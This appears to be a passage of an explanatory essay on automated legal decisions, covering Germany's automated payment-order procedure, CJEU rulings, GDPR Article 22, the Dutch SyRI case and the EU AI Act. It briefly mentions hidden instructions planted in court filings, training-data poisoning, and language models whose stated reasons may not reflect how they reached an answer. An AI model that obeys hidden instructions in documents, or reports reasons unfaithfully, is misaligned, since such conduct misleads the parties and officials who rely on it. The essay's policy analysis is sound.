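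Disclosure makes consent better informed. The Law360 article, written by contributors to Er and colleagues' collection, credits the association with being open about the model, its training data and its testing. But a builder who knows all this still cannot tell how the model will read a clause on late notice. Only published results, anonymized and grouped by type of dispute, would show that.

The parties' check of the summaries is probably the best safeguard, because each side knows its own evidence and has a strong reason to read carefully. The parties could notice a missing document like those in the English tribunals. But they never see the analysis or the draft award, so they cannot catch legal errors in either. Letting them comment on the draft would give them a chance to catch such errors, though it would take time and the losing side would raise many objections.

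Mondaq's *Would You Let AI Arbitrate Your Dispute?* notes that the association had published no firm guidance on how deeply the arbitrator who signs the award must review it and the submissions. Lisa Richman and Jessica Sabbath, two other contributors to Er and colleagues' collection, write that an arbitrator who relies on the AI's draft is more likely to miss errors, while one who examines all the evidence independently may save little time or money.

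A claimant's $2,500 fee covers both the association's charges and the arbitrator, which probably limits how much review the arbitrator can do. Gandall and colleagues assume a rate of $500 an hour for a small case, so the fee would buy at most five hours, and only if the association kept nothing. They estimate that an efficient arbitrator needs that long just to deal with the briefs. The arbitrator could use the time better by noting a provisional result before opening the AI's draft, and the association could keep that note with a record of every later change. A court would then have some evidence of whether the arbitrator or the AI decided the case.

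## European law on decisions without a human, and Germany's automated payment orders

A German court's software can order someone to pay a debt without their agreement, whereas companies that use the American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator have agreed to it. If the person does not object in time, the creditor can send a bailiff. The local court in Stuttgart introduced this automated payment-order procedure, the *Mahnverfahren*, on 1 October 1982, and the other German states gradually followed, according to Statistisches Landesamt Baden-Württemberg's *Modernisierung Online-Mahnverfahren* (2024).

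### How a claim becomes enforceable

1. The creditor enters the parties' names, the amount and a short description of the debt, without attaching any evidence.
2. The software checks the form. The court rejects applications with formal defects, but according to the European e-Justice Portal it does not check whether the debt exists.
3. The court sends the debtor a payment order. The debtor has two weeks from delivery to respond, according to FIM-Portal's *Mahn- und Vollstreckungsbescheid*, and can object by ticking a box, without giving reasons.
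4. An objection stops the procedure. The creditor must then drop the claim or prove it before a judge.
5. If the debtor stays silent, the creditor can ask for an enforcement order. The court issues this without examining the claim either, as the welfare charity Caritas explains in Caritas' *Gerichtliches Mahnverfahren*.
6. The debtor has a last two weeks to object. This brings the case before a judge, but the creditor can already start collecting, according to Service-Portal Berlin's *Mahn- und Vollstreckungsbescheid*.

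An enforcement order lasts 30 years, and each attempt to collect restarts the clock.

North Rhine-Westphalia, the most populous state, handled 1,802,138 payment-order cases in 2025 (Justiz NRW, *Geschäftsentwicklung der Mahnsachen vor den Amtsgerichten*, 2026). Its local courts received only 211,809 ordinary civil suits that year (Justiz NRW, *Geschäftsentwicklung der Zivilprozesssachen vor den Amtsgerichten*, 2026). Rhineland-Palatinate handled 447,411 payment-order cases in 2024 (Ministerium der Justiz Rheinland-Pfalz, *Übersicht über ausgewählte Geschäfte in der Justiz im Jahr 2024*, 2025), and Baden-Württemberg handled about 337,000 in 2023. Together, these three of the sixteen states handle roughly 2.6 million cases a year. The national total rose in 2024 for the second year running (Mantseris, *Überschuldungsindex 2025*, 2025).

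Most of these debts are presumably real, so a trial over each would waste time. The Stuttgart court takes 42 days on average from application to enforcement order. Like Robodebt, the procedure turns an unproved claim into a debt unless the recipient reacts, but a German debtor only has to tick a box to object, and the creditor must then produce the evidence.

A technical centre in Stuttgart maintains the single program that the states share, so a fault in it could affect every payment-order court. But the program does not decide who owes what, so it contains few legal rules that could be programmed wrongly. Faults that affect many cases are more likely to come from creditors. In Baden-Württemberg, businesses, lawyers and debt collectors sent 292,000 of the 337,000 applications as electronic data, many straight from accounting software. If a phone company's billing system keeps charging customers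 who have cancelled, the court's software will turn those charges into payment orders.

### Who objects, and who never sees the letter

Court statistics give only a rough range for the share of debtors who object. By 2022 the Stuttgart court had processed about 30 million cases and issued more than 20 million enforcement orders. Objections to the first order can therefore have stopped at most about a third of the cases, and that third also includes cases in which the debtor paid.

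The lower end comes from cases that reached a judge. In Bavaria, 24.2% of the suits that local courts finished in 2024 had begun as payment orders, according to figures on Verkündungsplattform Bayern, the state's official gazette. If the same share applies in North Rhine-Westphalia, about 51,000 suits there began this way, equal to 3% of the state's payment-order cases. The share of debtors who object must be higher than that, because some creditors give up after an objection and larger claims go to a higher court.

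None of these figures show how many claims were false. According to FIM-Portal, a German database of public services, anyone who receives an order must check for themselves whether they owe the money. Lenders have exploited this by using payment orders to collect on instalment loans with grossly excessive interest. In 1987 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that a lender could not enforce such an order if the lender could have known that a judge would reject the claim. The law now excludes consumer loans above a set interest rate from the procedure, and software can check whether a loan exceeds that rate.

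Unlike a spammer, a false creditor must pay a court fee for each application. If the fee is €40 and the invented debt is €200, each recipient who pays without objecting brings in €240, because the order adds the fee to the debt. The fraudster then breaks even if one recipient in six pays. The fraudster must also give the court a name and address, which thousands of angry recipients would then have.

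A free objection protects only people who receive the order and understand it. If 20,000 claims in a million are unfounded, 95% of the people affected get the letter, and 80% of those who get it object in time, then 4,800 unfounded claims still become enforceable. The phone company's mistake would lead to more, because the customers it wrongly billed may have cancelled when they moved house. If only half of them get the letter and 80% of those object in time, 12,000 of the 20,000 claims become enforceable. Moving house caused both the wrong bill and the missed letter, so a high average delivery rate is little evidence that the people who most need the notice receive it. Michigan's unemployment agency had the same problem with old addresses.

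German law offers some protection. A creditor cannot use the procedure if the court would have to serve the order by public notice, and someone who misses the final deadline through no fault of their own can ask the court to reopen it. But a letter in the right letterbox normally counts as delivered, even if the recipient is too ill or frightened to open it.

The courts could also use the objections they already receive. If debtors normally object to 10% of orders but object to 40% of one company's, the software could hold that company's other applications until it supplied its contracts. This would also protect customers who had not objected. It would miss a company whose victims rarely open their post, so the courts would also need to check a random sample of unopposed claims.

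### Unfair terms in uncontested claims

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) has doubted for more than a decade that the chance to object is enough. In *Banco Español de Crédito* (2012), a Spanish bank sought a payment order on a car loan that charged 29% interest on late payments. The judge cut the rate to 19% although the borrower had not objected. The bank appealed because Spanish law did not let judges examine the term on their own initiative at that stage.

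The CJEU ruled that EU consumer law requires judges to have this power if they have the necessary facts and law before them. It saw a significant risk that consumers would not object, because the deadline was short, a lawsuit would cost too much compared with the debt, or they did not know their rights. The bank won on one point, because the CJEU also ruled that a judge who finds a term unfair must disregard it and may not replace it with a milder one. The CJEU reasoned that lenders would otherwise have little to lose by using unfair terms.

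Spain later had court registrars, instead of judges, issue payment orders. A registrar could not examine the contract for unfair terms, and if the debtor did not respond, neither could the judge who enforced the order. In *Finanmadrid* (2016), the CJEU held that this broke EU law, because the judge who enforces an order must be able to check for unfair terms if the official who issued it could not.

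This reasoning is a problem for Germany, where the software never receives the contract and the claim is normally not reopened at enforcement. Germany could argue that *Banco Español de Crédito* concerned courts that had the relevant facts, but a state could then avoid the duty by never asking for them, which is hard to reconcile with *Finanmadrid*.

EU law does not prohibit automation as such. The European order for payment, an EU procedure for cross-border debts, requires the court to examine whether a claim appears founded, and expressly allows this examination to be automated. A program could also compare the interest rate with a legal limit, but it would be less reliable at identifying a clause that is unfair only in context.

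### Article 22 and its exceptions

The general rule on automated decisions is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. American courts applying due process weigh how much procedure the risk of error justifies, whereas Article 22 starts with a ban. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) called Article 22 a prohibition in principle that applies even if the person never invokes it.

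The ban has three exceptions. An organisation may decide by machine if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's rights. Where the organisation relies on a contract or consent, people must at least be able to give their point of view, contest the decision and get a human to intervene. Public authorities will usually rely on the third exception, for which the article does not list these minimum rights. The CJEU closed most of this gap by ruling that a law authorising such decisions must provide them too. The law must also require sound statistical methods and measures that keep the risk of errors low.

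Payment orders probably fit this last exception, because Germany's code of civil procedure allows machine processing and an objection sends the case to a judge. Robodebt probably would not have qualified, since no statute authorised its calculation.

Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, a decision counts as "solely" automated unless someone with the authority and competence to change it was meaningfully involved. A routine signature is therefore not enough, but proving that a signature was routine is as hard as it is under Brazil's rule on human review.

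### When a score is already a decision

*OQ v Land Hessen* began when a lender refused a German woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, the country's best-known credit agency. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her. It gave her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it had made no decision itself, because the lender had refused the loan.

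The CJEU disagreed. The referring German court had found that banks almost always refuse a consumer's loan application if the score is too low. The judges held that producing a score is itself an automated decision when others draw so strongly on it. Otherwise neither company would have to explain the outcome, because SCHUFA would not count as the decision-maker and the bank would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

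A benefits office that buys a fraud score could be in the same position as the bank. If examiners nearly always refuse the claims it flags, the flag itself may count as the decision, even though an examiner signs the refusal. The ruling does not set a percentage for how often a score must be followed for this to apply. A commentary in Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the ruling rests on the German court's factual finding, so a supplier could argue that its own customers rely on the score less.

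How often examiners follow a score is also weak evidence of how much they rely on it, because an examiner who studies every file will still agree with an accurate score most of the time. An agency could measure reliance by giving examiners copies of old files with the scores changed at random. If they refuse 90 of 100 claims with a bad score and 15 of 100 comparable claims with a good one, the score strongly influences their decisions. Refusal counts of 40 and 38 would suggest that it has little effect.

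### What an explanation must contain

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her credit insufficient. The GDPR entitles people in this position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the press release on the judgment, sets out what this means:

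- The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how.
- It may be appropriate to show how far different data would have changed the result.
- Simply handing over the algorithm is not enough, because most people could not understand it.
- If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the person may see.

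If the Robodebt letters had shown how actual payslips would change the result, people with irregular work could have seen the error.

The duty to describe the procedure actually applied is harder to meet with a language model, because the reasons it writes may not be what produced its answer. An agency could meet this duty more safely by having the model extract facts from the file, then applying a fixed, published rule to decide the claim.

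### Secret risk scoring in the Netherlands

A Dutch court went further and rejected a whole system without finding that any individual decision was wrong. SyRI (System Risk Indication) combined government records, such as those on work, taxes, benefits, debts and housing, and produced reports on people who might be committing benefit, tax or labour fraud. Officials then decided whether to investigate. The government used SyRI in poorer neighbourhoods and kept the risk model secret, arguing that people could otherwise adapt their behaviour.

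In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim. But it could not check how the model worked or whether it discriminated, and the law did not require officials to tell people that SyRI had flagged them. The judges did not decide whether a risk report was an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, because the Convention alone settled the case.

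The ruling covers tools that Article 22 may not cover, since SyRI only sorted cases for investigation. It also rightly puts the burden on the state, because a family under investigation cannot show that a secret model is biased, while the state can at least let a court or an independent expert test it.

### The attempt to loosen Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a "Digital Omnibus", a law to simplify several EU rules on data. It would have rewritten Article 22 as a list of situations in which automated decisions are allowed, and made clear that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that this moved the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

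The difference between a right and a prohibition matters most when a fault affects many people at once. A regulator can enforce a prohibition for everyone, including people who cannot invoke a right because they never learn that a machine decided their case. Businesses can fairly object that the present wording leaves them unsure when a contract makes automation necessary.

The member states' governments then began revising the proposal in the Council, which circulated a first draft on 20 February 2026 (Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026)). According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, that draft dropped the proposed weakening of Article 22. Negotiations were continuing in April, and the existing article remained in force.

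### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates the systems themselves. It lists high-risk uses, and several are forms of adjudication:

- deciding whether people qualify for essential public benefits, or granting, reducing, revoking or reclaiming them;
- scoring people's creditworthiness;
- helping authorities examine applications for asylum, visas or residence permits;
- helping courts research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case, and similar uses in alternative dispute resolution, which should cover an AI arbitrator.

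Developers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseers must be able to understand its limits, watch for their own automation bias, override its output and stop it. The system must also be appropriately accurate and robust against errors and faults, and the developer must declare its level of accuracy. Its cybersecurity must address attempts to poison the training data, and also inputs designed to make the model fail, a description that fits hidden instructions in a court filing well.

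These duties cover more of the problem than Article 22 does, but they largely fail to address correlated failure, because a declared accuracy does not show whether errors are scattered or occur all at once. The Act mentions redundancy as a way to achieve robustness, but a backup model may fail on the same cases as the first.

The Act also exempts some listed systems that perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, unless they profile people. A developer might describe a tool that summarises case files as doing only such a task, even though leaving something out of a summary can change the result.

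The Act's definition of AI leaves a larger gap. It excludes software that only follows rules written entirely by people, so the Act would probably not have applied to Robodebt's averaging or MiDAS's logic trees. Article 22 covers automated processing of any kind, including such software.

| System | Automated decision under Article 22? | High-risk under the AI Act? |
|---|---|---|
| Payment-order software with fixed rules | Probably, but national law authorises it | Probably not |
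| Benefit software with fixed rules, like Robodebt's | Yes, if no official examines the case | Probably not |
| Learned model that scores benefit claims | Yes, if officials draw strongly on the score | Yes |
| Language model that drafts judgments | Only if the judge's part is a formality | Yes |

The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but a separate omnibus law on AI has postponed them. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025, and Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement on 7 May 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes the change as a clear timeline for the high-risk rules. The law took effect on 27 July, and the duties for the uses listed above now begin on 2 December 2027 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

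Delay gives courts and agencies time to prepare, but they can buy and install systems in the meantime. The Act as adopted in 2024 also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make high-risk systems they already used comply with its requirements for such systems. A benefits office could therefore decide claims for several years with a model that has never had to meet those requirements.

### Is there a right to a human judge?

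Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a hearing by an independent and impartial tribunal. The drafters had no reason in 1950 to specify that the tribunal must be human. Germany's constitution entrusts judicial power to "the judges", which lawyers there generally read as meaning people. The AI Act's preamble states that AI may support judges but that final decision-making must remain a human activity.

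One argument for this position does not depend on how accurate a program's decisions are. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue that in a democracy, those who judge should themselves be open to judgment. A judge who evicts a tenant can imagine being evicted and lives under the same law, but a program does neither.

Another argument against automation is that it could make courts less independent. A government that wants a thousand judges to favour landlords has to appoint or pressure them one by one, and some will refuse. If the courts run one program, whoever controls the next update could change every judgment overnight. This objection is weaker if the code is public and outsiders can test it, as with French tax law, but a language model has no comparable text to read.

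In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), by contrast, Aziz Huq doubts that there is a good general case for such a right, since human decisions are also opaque and biased. He proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead. An asylum seeker whose chances depend on which judge hears the case might well prefer that.

A middle position is that machines may decide simple cases if a human hearing is always available. In *Öztürk v. Germany* (1984), the European Court of Human Rights allowed administrative authorities to punish minor offences, provided the person could challenge the decision before a tribunal that met the standards of Article 6. If an official who is not a judge may decide first, a program arguably may too. Since 2017, German administrative law has allowed fully automated decisions where a law authorises them and the authority has no discretion or room for judgement.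 This rule would cover a benefit that depends only on age and income, but not one that depends on whether a claimant had "reasonable" grounds to refuse a job.

This middle view is the most convincing, but it needs conditions that depend on whom the delay harms. A debtor who objects to the first payment order doesn't have to pay unless the creditor wins in court, whereas a claimant whom software wrongly refuses goes without money until the hearing. An agency could reduce that harm by letting software grant claims but not refuse them, as the US Department of Veterans Affairs does for some survivors' benefits.

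Courts must also be able to provide hearings when many people need them at once. North Rhine-Westphalia's local courts ended 2025 with 96,515 civil suits pending, according to Justiz NRW. If a creditor's fault sent an extra 10% of the year's payment-order cases to those courts, they would receive about 180,000 new suits, nearly tripling the number pending. Everyone would still have a right to a human judge, but many would wait a long time to see one. The courts could avoid most of those hearings by deciding a few representative cases, suspending the rest and applying the result to all the claims that share the fault.
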